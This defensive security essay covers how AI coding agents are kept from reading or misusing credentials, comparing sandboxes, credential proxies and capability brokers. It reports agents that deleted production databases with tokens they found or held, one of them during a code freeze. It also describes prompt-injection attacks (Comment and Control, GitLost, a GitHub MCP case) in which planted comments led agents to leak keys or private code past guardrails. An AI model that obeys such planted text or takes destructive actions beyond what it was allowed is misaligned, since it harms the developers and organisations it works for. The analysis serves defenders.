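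On a rented cloud machine, code may be able to get credentials even when none are stored in its environment or on disk. Cloud providers run a metadata service that the machine can reach at a fixed local address, commonly 169.254.169.254. If the owner has given the machine a role that, for example, lets it read certain storage, code on the machine can request temporary credentials with the role's permissions from this service. The request requires no password because being on the machine serves as proof of identity.

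Network separation closes this gap. A subprocess in its own network namespace has no direct route to the metadata address, and a firewall rule can block the address for everything the agent starts. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy that refuses any hostname that resolves only to local addresses, which include the metadata address. Until version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to.

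The check applies only to names. Access to numeric addresses depends on the list of allowed domains and the session's permission mode. In the mode that bypasses permissions, Claude Code allows hosts outside the list unless the user has turned on a stricter setting, so a request to the service's numeric address could presumably succeed. Running the agent on a machine without a role avoids this risk, because the service then has no cloud credentials to issue.

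### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack on three AI agents, at least one of which filtered its environment. Guan developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the companies behind all three agents confirmed the findings.

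The affected products run automatically on GitHub. Each reads text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment on a bug report, and each can run commands on a machine that holds credentials. The attacker needs only to post text:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines proposed changes for security flaws. A crafted title made it run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or in the job's log.
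- Google's Gemini CLI Action handles routine coding tasks. A bug report's title and comments together got past its guardrails and obtained a complete API key.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent works on tasks that people assign to it. The researchers hid their instructions in a comment that does not appear on the rendered page. This attack required a person to assign the bug report to Copilot, whereas the others started without any action from the victim.

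The attack on Copilot directly tests stripping the environment. GitHub used both an environment filter and a network firewall, but the researchers bypassed both and found secrets. SecurityWeek does not explain how they bypassed the filter. They most likely read the parent process's environment, since Anthropic responded to a flaw in its own product by blocking ps, a standard tool that lists running processes and can display their environment variables. They then sent the secrets out through GitHub itself, which the firewall has to allow.

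In response, Google added more instructions to the prompt the model receives at the start of each job. Anthropic classed the problem as critical and blocked the ps command. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Google paid the researchers $1,337, GitHub paid $500 and Anthropic paid $100.

Guan objects that with these changes, an agent still reads strangers' text on the same machine that holds powerful tools and production secrets. Google's extra instructions leave Gemini with the same tools. Guan argues that Anthropic should have given the reviewer only the tools that a security review requires, instead of removing one tool from a broad set.

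The criticism of Google's fix seems right. Instructing a model not to reveal a key may make an attack harder, but the model can still access the key, and an attacker could persuade it to ignore the instruction. Blocking ps is sturdier because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but on Linux ps reads its information from /proc, and other programs can read the same files. Guan argues from the design that the attack still works in principle after Anthropic's fix, but he did not attempt a full bypass.

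A separate PID namespace would address the weakness more directly than a ban on one tool, because a shell command could not see the agent program with any tool. Claude Code's scrub would still leave the GitHub token in the command's own environment, where an injected instruction could print it. Guan's proposal covers that case as well, because a reviewer that can read a proposed change and post a comment, but can't run shell commands, has no command to print the token with.

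### Where stripping pays off

Stripping secrets from the environment works best against accidental leaks. When the assistant with the missing configuration file listed the environment variables, stripping would have kept the passwords out of that list, but it would not have stopped the assistant from reading whole configuration files. Many programs also print their variables when they crash or run in debug mode, and stripping keeps keys out of that output too.

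Stripping the environment also defeats malicious code that looks only at its own variables. This is useful because copying those variables is among the easiest things a hostile package can do. An attacker who expects stripping can search files and other processes too, so the protection lasts only until attackers do this. Stripping becomes much harder to get around when the code also has separate views of the disk, the process list and the network, because these block the other easy ways to find credentials.

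Removing secrets from the environment helps less with code that needs a key to do its job, such as a skill that reads someone's email. An allowlist can withhold the GitHub token and the database password from that skill, but it has to include the mailbox credential, which the skill can then print. To withhold that credential too, another process has to hold it and make the authenticated requests for the skill.

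## Keeping the key outside the sandbox

A credential proxy holds the real keys and adds them to requests as they leave the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent's code runs. The code has only a worthless placeholder string. The email skill could then read a mailbox without having the credential, and a leftover debugging line would print only the placeholder.

Keeping the key outside the sandbox also protects against an attack that stripping doesn't stop. Developers often run the agent program inside the sandbox, along with the commands it starts. If an injected instruction makes the program read its own environment, as in the attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action, the attacker finds a placeholder instead of the model key.

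### One request through the proxy

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) documents one such proxy in unusual detail. The open-source system it describes runs each agent job in a small virtual machine with no network card. The code can reach the internet only through a proxy on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine.

Suppose the developer with the failing test runs the agent in Tracekit Box and registers the GitHub token for api.github.com. A request to GitHub then goes through six steps:

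1. The code sends the placeholder. In the virtual machine, the variable that would normally hold the token contains "tkbox_GH_" followed by 32 hexadecimal digits. The code puts this string in the Authorization line, or header, of its request.
2. The proxy checks the destination against the developer's list of approved hosts.
3. The proxy opens the encrypted connection. HTTPS would normally encrypt the request all the way from the code to GitHub, so the proxy could not change it. The proxy therefore presents its own certificate for api.github.com. The virtual machine accepts the certificate because Tracekit Box has told it to trust the proxy's certificate authority, the issuer that signed it.
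4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy forwards the request over a second encrypted connection, after verifying GitHub's genuine certificate. It records which secret it used and for which host, but not the secret's value.
6. The proxy searches GitHub's response for the token and overwrites any copy before the response enters the virtual machine.

The third step would let anyone with the proxy's signing key impersonate websites to the code. Tracekit Box limits this risk by creating a new certificate authority for each job and restricting it to hosts that have a registered secret. By default, Tracekit Box leaves HTTPS traffic to other hosts encrypted. A placeholder could leak through one of those connections but would be useless to whoever received it.

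### Exact hosts and one header

If a proxy replaced the placeholder in every request, the code could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the proxy would fill in the real token on the way. Tracekit Box therefore ties each secret to exact host names, without wildcards, and to a single header.

The limit to one header matters because even an approved host can publish what it receives. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes a more permissive design in that open-source agent program. Its proxy also requires exact host names, but it replaces placeholders in web addresses, headers and request bodies. This helps with services that need the key in an unusual place. But if the developer registered a GitHub token this way, the code could put the placeholder in a public comment. The proxy would swap in the real token, and GitHub would publish it.

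Tracekit Box would block that comment, because it rejects a placeholder outside the right header on any connection it can read. It also checks whether requests contain the real value, in case the code obtained it another way. It looks for five forms: plain text, the percent-encoding used in web addresses, the escaped form used in JSON, hexadecimal, and base64, which represents binary data as text.

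The proxy removes the same five forms from responses. It keeps each response the same length so that the length stated in the header remains correct. It asks the approved hosts for uncompressed responses because compressed ones would be harder to search. On connections to those hosts, it also refuses partial responses and WebSockets, which are long-lived connections that carry messages in both directions.

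Before a job starts, Tracekit Box searches the project's files, the environment variables and the command line for registered secrets, and doesn't run the job if it finds one. It also leaves .env files, private keys and cloud credentials out of the copy of the project that the virtual machine receives. In the running example, this would keep the production password away from the test runner even though the developer never registered it. But Tracekit Box chooses which files to leave out by name, so an unregistered password in an ordinary source file would still reach the virtual machine.

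### Thirteen checks and nine bugs

On 26 October 2026, Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which run the complete system on real hardware. Only two directly test how the proxy handles secrets. In one, a test server received the real secret in the Authorization header, while the code inside the virtual machine had only the placeholder. In the other, the code put the placeholder in a different header and the proxy blocked the request. A third check confirmed that the project's .env file was absent from the virtual machine. The remaining ten cover commands, network access and the return of the agent's changes.

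Ghosh points out that each check covers one representative case. The project tests unusual cases by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. Fuzzing found nine bugs, all since fixed, of which six were in the proxy. Four of those six could have exposed a secret:

- A request inside an encrypted connection could name a different website as its target. The proxy added the real key and sent the request to the approved host, which might then have passed it to the other site. The log would have named only the approved host.
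- The proxy did not redact responses with a status code below 100, which no normal server sends.
- The text that replaced a secret in a response could combine with the characters around it to spell out the secret again.
- If one secret's value contained another's, parts of it could survive in a response that arrived in pieces.

A fifth bug, outside the proxy, could show part of a mistyped secret in an error message. The other four bugs concerned blocked network addresses, a command name and the format of returned changes.

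None of the four proxy bugs would have appeared in an ordinary demonstration, and the 13 checks would not have caught them. To swap a placeholder for a key safely, the proxy has to interpret requests from hostile code exactly as the destination will, because small differences can send the key elsewhere. It is encouraging that the project looked for and reported such bugs. But nobody has yet put a capable agent in Tracekit Box and told it to get a key out, which would be a harder test than any of these.

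### Where the proxy sits

The simplest kind of credential proxy has a local address that the code calls instead of the real service. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends its model requests to the address in the variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. If that address belongs to a proxy on the same machine, the request can reach the proxy unencrypted. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the real service over an encrypted connection, without having to impersonate the service.

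*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this arrangement for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent has a companion container that holds its credentials and accepts requests at a local address. An earlier audit had found 12 API keys in a single agent's shell profile, including a GitHub token. NVIDIA's OpenShell, another agent sandbox, uses a local address for calls to the model. According to NVIDIA, a router outside the sandbox removes any credentials the code supplied and adds the real ones. Ghosh's comparison of sandboxes lists OpenShell among those that do not keep keys outside the sandbox, which seems wrong for the model key.

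A local address works only if the program lets the user change where it sends requests. Command-line tools that always call GitHub's own address need a proxy that intercepts their requests.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, has such a proxy on the developer's computer. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the proxy checks the destination, looks up the key on the developer's computer and rewrites the header. The variable inside the sandbox typically contains only "proxy-managed". This placeholder can be the same for everyone because the proxy overwrites the authentication header whatever it contains. To do so, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to the destinations concerned, and Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* notes that the sandbox already trusts Docker's certificate authority.

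Docker offers experimental "custom secrets" for services that do not fit its standard scheme. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, each has its own placeholder, which the proxy replaces only in the headers the developer has chosen.

Programs usually find a proxy on the host through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, but some programs ignore these variables. According to Anthropic, the built-in request function in Node.js does so by default. Docker sends traffic from such programs through a second, transparent proxy, but according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, only the first proxy adds keys. A program that bypasses the first proxy would therefore send "proxy-managed" as its key, and the service would reject the request. The real key wouldn't leak, but the developer may have trouble working out why the login failed.

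Companies that run sandboxes as an online service can avoid this problem by adding keys at the network layer. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, explains that LangChain controls the sandbox's network, so it does not have to rely on every program following the proxy settings. The proxy normally decrypts only HTTPS traffic to hosts for which the user has written a rule (LangChain, *Sandbox auth proxy*). Vercel also decrypts traffic only for the domains that need it, and it gives each sandbox its own certificate authority (Vercel, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). Cloudflare has a similar service, in which code running outside the sandbox attaches the credentials (Cloudflare, *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, 2026).

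| Location of the proxy | What it requires | Which programs it fails for |
|---|---|---|
| A local address | A setting that changes where the program sends requests | Those with a fixed address |
| The host, through proxy settings | Programs that follow the settings and trust the proxy's certificate authority | Those that ignore the settings or accept only the service's own certificate |
| The network layer | Control of the sandbox's network, and programs that trust the proxy's certificate authority | Those that accept only the service's own certificate |

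The network layer is the most reliable place to add a key for unreviewed code, because the code cannot bypass it. However, adding keys there requires users to trust the sandbox company with them.

### The Corvic experiments

Kenney and colleagues made the most direct published attempt to find a key from inside such a system, testing their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The vault stores each key in a "connector", a record that ties the key to one service's address. Code in the sandbox receives only the connector's name.

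The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and one with a connector for GitHub. In both, they ran Python code inside the sandbox to search for the key or try to get the vault to send it to the wrong place. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance.

Each experiment had a positive control, a request to the connector's own service that should succeed. The negative controls were requests that should not receive the key. Some went to echo services, which send a request back so that the caller can see exactly what arrived. Another went to OpenAI's API, which should have reported that the request had no credentials. Both kinds of control are necessary because a sandbox without internet access would also leak nothing.

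All 16 probes gave the expected result. Five tested whether the vault added the key only for the right host, and one tested whether an authorised request worked. The other ten covered environment variables, the file system, disclosure to other services, the code's own view of its requests, and the cloud metadata service, with two probes for each.

In the GitHub experiment, the code logged in without supplying a credential. A request it prepared for GitHub contained no Authorization header, so the vault must have added the header after the request left the code's control. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and the process's environment file, which the code could read, contained no recognisable key. None of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed. Three echo services returned no authorization header, and OpenAI reported missing credentials in both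 experiments. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services timed out after six seconds.

The FRED connector leaked nothing, but it failed its positive control. FRED expects the key as a parameter in the web address. The connector's configuration put it in the Authorization header instead, so FRED replied that the request had no key.

This failure is not among the 16 probes because the researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure. But the 16 do include the successful GitHub login, so the perfect score somewhat overstates the result. The failure also weakens the rest of the FRED experiment. Without a successful login, there is no evidence that the vault added the FRED key to any request, so the key's absence from the echo services shows little. The evidence that the vault sends a key to the right host and withholds it from others comes almost entirely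 from the GitHub experiment.

The search for keys could also have missed a key in an unfamiliar format, because it relied on variable names and the formats of common tokens. In their study of skills, Chen and colleagues planted fake keys with unique markers, so they could recognise a leaked key whatever its format.

Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, in which a service tells the caller to try another address. If a proxy follows a redirect and sends the key with it, the key can reach a site the developer never approved. OpenClaw's proxy avoids this by not following redirects and by checking each new request separately. The researchers also did not test a compromised destination service. No credential proxy could protect an ordinary bearer token in that case, because it has to send the service the real token.

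### "No real secret to exfiltrate"

Some vendors promise more than these experiments support. Docker writes on its blog that a fully compromised sandbox "contains no real secret to exfiltrate". Docker's example is an August 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a popular package for building software, prompted any AI coding agent on the machine to search for files likely to hold secrets. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets, of which more than 1,100 were still valid when it checked.

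Docker argues that the same search would find nothing in its sandbox, because the sandbox doesn't contain the developer's home folder and its environment variables hold only placeholders. It invites readers to test this by printing the OpenAI key variable inside a sandbox, which should show "proxy-managed". A user writing on DZone searched the environment after an agent had made dozens of API calls and found no keys.

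These checks show that the proxy hides keys registered with it, but not that the sandbox is free of other secrets. By default, Docker's command for starting an agent shares the current folder with the sandbox. Docker's documentation warns that files such as .env remain readable, even in a mode that gives the agent a private copy of the project. In the running example, the production password is in such a file, and a malicious package could send it to any destination the network rules allow. A better check would be to search the shared folder for passwords and keys from inside the sandbox.

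Code can also leave behind a script that later runs outside the sandbox. If the agent can write to the developer's real project folder, it can add a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. The hook then runs on the host with the developer's permissions and can look for the real keys there. Docker warns that these hooks do not appear in the usual list of changes, and its private-copy mode prevents the agent from writing them. Tracekit Box goes further by returning the agent's work as a set of proposed changes and requiring explicit consent for files that control automated jobs.

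A service can also issue new secrets in its responses. When an agent signs in through OAuth, the provider sends back an access token, and a proxy that did not intercept it would pass a working token to the sandbox. Docker intercepts the exchange for the sign-ins it manages, although the developer of an agent package can turn this off. Many services also let an authenticated user create additional keys. If the code requests one through the proxy, the new key would arrive in plain text, because a filter that searches for known values cannot recognise a new one.

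Docker's claim would be accurate if it covered only keys that the developer has registered and removed from everywhere else. Even that limited protection is a considerable improvement over what the machines in the Nx attack had. But the developer has to inventory the keys first, and Maiti's discovery of 12 keys in one shell profile suggests many teams would find that uncomfortable.

### Services that repeat the key

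A proxy can control where it sends a key, but the service that receives the key may send it back. Error messages sometimes repeat the request's headers, and some services have debugging pages that show callers everything they sent. The code could then read the real key in the response. Corvic's experiments did not cover this case, because none of their echo services were hosts that should have received the key.

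Filtering the response helps, but vendors differ in how much they filter. Varlock's *Credential proxy* describes a product that runs on the developer's machine and looks only for exact copies of the key, in uncompressed text responses of up to 2 MB. Compressed responses pass through unchecked, and the code can request compression. Varlock therefore advises developers to assume that an agent can recover a key from any approved host that includes it in a response.

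Docker checks for four forms of a key (the original, JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and base64) and rejects partial responses, but it does this only for custom secrets, not for the standard GitHub and model provider keys. Docker also warns that a service could split a key across separate fields. OpenClaw states that its rules do not prevent an approved host from repeating a key. Tracekit Box has the strictest filter of the four, but it also relies on a fixed list of encodings, so a service could presumably get a key past the filter by returning it in two halves.

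Choosing destinations carefully is safer than depending on the filter. Varlock says real APIs rarely repeat credentials, which is probably true of a large provider's main address. The risk is harder to judge with wildcards, which Docker allows for custom secrets. A rule that covers every subdomain of a company's website may include a forgotten test server that repeats whatever it receives.

### Databases, SSH and signed requests

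The test suite in the running example needs a database. Databases such as PostgreSQL log in through their own protocols rather than HTTP, so there is no Authorization header to rewrite. LangChain lets PostgreSQL, Redis and SSH connections through unchanged, so the sandbox must contain any password they need. This is another reason to use a disposable database with no real data.

If the code needs a real database, the developer can give it a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox. The code sends a query to the tool, which logs in with the real password and returns the result. Anthropic describes this as one of two main approaches for services other than the model. The other is a proxy that intercepts traffic, which requires decrypting the code's requests. A custom tool avoids that decryption, but someone has to write or install one for each service, whereas a proxy works for any service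 that accepts a key in a header.

Some newer uses of HTTP also cause problems. On hosts that have a key, Varlock does not support WebSockets or gRPC, a common protocol for communication between programs. OpenClaw can add a key to the request that opens a WebSocket, but not to the messages that follow.

SSH works differently because a private key never has to leave the SSH agent. At login, the SSH agent signs data with the key, and the other machine checks the signature. Docker makes the host's SSH agent available inside the sandbox by default, although the newest kind of agent package must request it. The code cannot copy the private key, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature. A developer who doesn't need SSH in the sandbox should turn off access to the SSH agent.

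Replacing placeholders also doesn't work for services that require signed requests. A program that calls Amazon's cloud normally uses its secret key to calculate a signature over the request, then sends the signature instead of the key. If the program has only a placeholder, it calculates the wrong signature, and the proxy finds no placeholder in the request to replace. The proxy has to sign the request itself, which general-purpose proxies that only replace text cannot do. LangChain therefore has a separate type of rule for Amazon's cloud.

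OpenClaw's proxy handles a simpler version of the problem. In HTTP's basic login scheme, a program joins the user name and password and encodes them in base64, which hides the placeholder from a plain text search. The proxy decodes the login, replaces the placeholder and re-encodes the login. It doesn't decode base64 anywhere else, so a service with its own encoding would reject the login. A proxy also can't help when the code uses a secret entirely within the sandbox, for example to decrypt a file.

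### One program with all the keys

Keeping keys in a proxy makes them easier to manage, because they can be replaced in one place and their use recorded in one log. It also makes the proxy an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets belonging to applications it hosted. The company advised affected users to replace their credentials. There is no evidence that the intruder took every secret, but users had to treat all the affected ones as exposed.

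On a developer's own computer, the proxy may be poorly separated from the code. Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent unless the developer adds a sandbox. Varlock acknowledges that a determined agent could start a process outside the proxy and fetch the secrets from where the developer stores them. The placeholder would still prevent accidental leaks, but hostile code could bypass it much as it bypasses a stripped environment. A virtual machine or a separate container provides much stronger separation.

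The host must also protect its own copy of the keys. Docker keeps them in the operating system's protected store where there is one. On Linux machines without one, it saves them in a file that only the owner's account can read. Docker can also run a command on the host to fetch a key when the proxy needs it. If that command is a script in a folder the agent can write to, the agent could change the script and run its own code on the host with the developer's permissions. Docker therefore tells users to keep such scripts out of shared folders.

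A proxy failure can also stop the agents that depend on it. If the part of OpenClaw that handles this traffic fails, protected requests stop until someone restarts the gateway. LangChain's proxy can ask a company's own login service for a fresh credential, and Loganathan says the proxy rejects the agent's request if that service doesn't respond properly. Blocking the request is the right response, because sending it without a credential would rarely help, and keeping a fallback copy of the key inside the sandbox would expose it to the agent's code.

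A rule that is too broad is harder to notice than an outage because it produces no error, whereas Corvic's FRED connector failed visibly because the service rejected the request. In LangChain's system, for example, a rule for paths matching /v1/* also applies to /v10, so the proxy may add a key to requests the developer did not mean to cover. Even with correct rules, the proxy adds the key to any matching request, including one from a malicious package.

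## Misusing a key without reading it

Suppose the developer with the failing test has moved the GitHub token into a credential proxy and approved api.github.com as its destination. The proxy adds the token to requests sent there, and GitHub accepts them because the token is valid. A malicious package running with the tests cannot read the token, but it can still use it for anything the token permits, such as copying the source code of a private repository, uploading a change with a hidden flaw or deleting a branch.

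Attackers can misuse a key without reading it, which is the main argument against relying on key isolation alone. They generally want a token for what it lets them do, and they can still do much of that under isolation, though only while their code or instructions are active in the sandbox. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyses security gaps in multi-agent systems, lists this misuse ("The agent is authorized; the use is not intended") separately from token theft.

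### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, in a system folder that also held the company's billing records. The compiler recorded usage statistics in that folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

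One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to open that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the bills even though the user never acquired the compiler's permission.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to write debugging output with the user's authority and statistics with its own, but had no way to indicate which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed every other sensitive file in the folder, and banning writes to the whole folder would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there.

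His solution is a capability, a reference that identifies one thing and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

In the running example, the proxy is in the compiler's position. It holds the developer's authority and uses it for code that may serve someone else's purposes. With prompt injection, the agent is a confused deputy too, because it reads the developer's request and a stranger's text in the same context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices. An email in the inbox requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service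 receives a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the request.

Hardy's solution only partly applies to agents. The compiler was not malicious and only needed a way to keep two authorities apart, whereas a hijacked agent with capabilities for two repositories could deliberately use the wrong one. An agent with a capability for only one repository could not access the other, but it could still damage the one it can access.

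### GitLost

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, described in *Under the hood* (2026), is much like the system in the example. An agent performs automated jobs on a repository from a container without secrets, while separate containers hold the credentials for GitHub and for the model. GitHub acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence can cause trouble without holding secrets, for instance by flooding a project with pointless bug reports.

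The agent can therefore read from GitHub but not write to it directly. It puts its proposed comments and changes in a buffer. When it finishes, other software discards any whose type isn't allowed, limits their number (for instance, to three proposed code changes per run), and removes secrets and other unwanted content.

In July 2026 the security company Noma Labs disclosed GitLost, an attack on this system. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the workflow started when someone assigned a bug report. It then read the report and posted a comment in response, with access to both the organisation's public and private repositories. The researchers posted a report that looked like a request from sales leadership. The agent fetched README files, which usually introduce a project, from both kinds of repository and published them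 in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but the researchers varied their wording until one version got past them.

The token did not have to leave its container for the attack to work. The workflow was meant to post comments, and a filter that scans for keys would not flag an ordinary README file.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. Both seem right. No filter can reliably recognise every manipulative request, but a workflow that answers bug reports on a public project rarely needs to read private projects. Without that access, the same injection would have revealed nothing private.

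Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack in May 2025. A user asked an agent connected to GitHub's own MCP server to look at the open bug reports in a public repository, and a planted report led the agent to copy private data into a publicly visible code change. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers blamed the architecture rather than the server's code.

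### Deletions without an attacker

GitLost and the Invariant attack were demonstrations, but agents have done real damage with valid keys when nobody was attacking. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes rental management software. Techzine reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own.

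Railway, which hosted the database, published its own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to request the deletion. The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted the database immediately.

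The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Railway recovered all of the customer's data. According to Abdelwahab, the backups had only appeared to be gone.

Key isolation could have prevented this deletion, because an agent cannot find a token that is not on the machine. But if the developer had registered the same token with a proxy so that the agent could manage the staging environment, the proxy would also have added it to the deletion request.

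In other incidents, the agent didn't have to search for a key. Fortune (2025) reports that during a freeze on code changes, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club in March 2026 while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar failures inside the company, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In all of these cases the agent had working access, so hiding the key's value would probably have changed nothing.

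### Ratings before and after isolation

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without their vault. For each threat they multiplied likelihood by impact, both on a scale from 1 to 5. These five scores show where the team expects isolation to help:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in its surroundings | 20 | 4 |
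| Code sends a credential to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

These expert judgements only rank priorities, so a fall from 20 to 4 does not mean the vault removes four-fifths of the danger. But it makes sense that the scores fall sharply for threats that involve someone obtaining the key and barely fall for excessive permissions. Storing a token in a vault doesn't change what GitHub allows its holder to do.

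The drop in the prompt injection score from 25 to 12 looks generous. If both ratings are whole numbers, 25 must be 5 times 5 and 12 must be 3 times 4, so the team lowered likelihood as well as impact. A vault reduces the impact because a hijacked agent can no longer hand over the key, but it does not make a model less likely to follow planted text. The lower likelihood may refer to attacks that do harm, however. Kenney and colleagues suggest testing a vault-protected agent on an established injection benchmark, which would measure the risk that the team estimated.

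### A broker that accepts only certain requests

A developer can also restrict the requests that receive the key. CapSeal, the research prototype that Jin and colleagues described in April 2026, replaces the general proxy with a broker, a program that performs only approved kinds of action. An HTTP request goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so the process cannot simply claim to be another one.
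2. The agent requests permission for one kind of action, such as sending chat requests to a certain address with a certain key.
3. The broker's policy engine grants the permission, refuses it or demands further approval. If it grants the permission, the agent receives a handle, which works only in that session, expires after a set time and covers a limited number of calls.
4. The agent submits the handle with the content of its request. To stop anyone from replaying an old message, the broker checks a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp.
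5. The broker compares the request's method (whether it reads or submits data, for example), host and path with the permitted ones. It also limits the size and headers, and checks that the body has the permitted structure.
6. If every check passes, the broker adds the key, sends the request and records it in a log designed to reveal tampering.

The handle is close to what Hardy meant by a capability. If it permitted only adding a comment to one bug report, the malicious package in the running example could not use it to copy a private repository.

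The check on the body matters because Railway's API receives queries and deletions at the same address, and only the body names the operation. A rule about hosts and paths could not have told the PocketOS deletion from a harmless query. A rule about the body would have to list the permitted operations, since one that required only that the operation be text would also have allowed the deletion.

For SSH, CapSeal's broker runs the command itself. In one of the paper's examples, a handle permits one approved form of command on one machine under one user account, with at most three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also checks the remote machine's identity against a stored key. This is much stricter than letting the sandbox use an SSH agent, which doesn't limit what the code does after it logs in. But existing tools that expect an SSH agent need changes.

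### What the CapSeal tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly. They used scripted scenarios with fixed prompts. Some prompts were meant to make the agent reveal a key, and others were meant to make it use the key on a forbidden host, path or command.

| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
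| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate requests completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row is good evidence for isolation because the HTTP key leaked in every trial with the baselines and in none with CapSeal. Across 500 measured trials for each protocol, CapSeal added a median of only 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The servers were local and the SSH figure excludes the login, but the delay would be negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

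The results do not show that narrowing prevents misuse, because the attempts at unauthorised use failed against the baselines as well as against CapSeal. The researchers would need to test an attack that succeeds without CapSeal's broker to learn whether the broker stops it.

The tests also counted requests as unauthorised only if they fell outside the permitted scope, so a harmful request to the right host in the right form would not have counted. The case for narrowing the scope therefore depends on the design, which is persuasive for requests the rules exclude but gives little evidence about those they allow.

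### Rules about values

Many agents act through tools, functions that the agent program offers to the model. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call is acceptable. A payment agent may need a tool for issuing refunds, but that doesn't make every refund to every account acceptable. An audit of LlamaIndex, LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents found that all of them limit the available tools by default, but none applies a fixed rule to the values in each call unless the developer adds one.

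Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, allows a call only if the tool and any restricted values, such as account numbers, are on approved lists and any payment is below a set limit. Some calls also need a key that prevents accidental repetition. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, while ScopeGate blocked the same call.

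ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that retried after being given the reason for each refusal. In a separate check, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests were small, and ScopeGate's author designed them. Rules can easily have gaps. An earlier version accepted "not a number", a special value for invalid arithmetic, as a payment amount.

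Mellafe Zuvic argues that the rules must come from the operator, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt any rule the model helps to write. This is a potential weakness in CapSeal, where the agent proposes the scope of its own handle. That is safe only if the policy engine refuses requests that are too broad.

Where the check runs also matters for coding agents. The agent program runs the test suite as a single tool call, but a malicious package inside the suite can then send hundreds of requests that no tool-call rule examines. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the same rules can run in a gateway for outgoing traffic. The gateway is the better choice for unreviewed code, provided that all the code's outgoing traffic has to pass through it.

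Fixed rules take little time to apply, but someone has to write and maintain them. At Tymshare, according to Hardy, each new exception to the rules for opening files created security problems, each new restriction broke legitimate programs, and the final version of the rules needed fourteen logical operators. A developer with one repository can probably manage a short list of permitted requests. A company whose agents use dozens of services will find it harder and may be tempted to allow all requests to a host.

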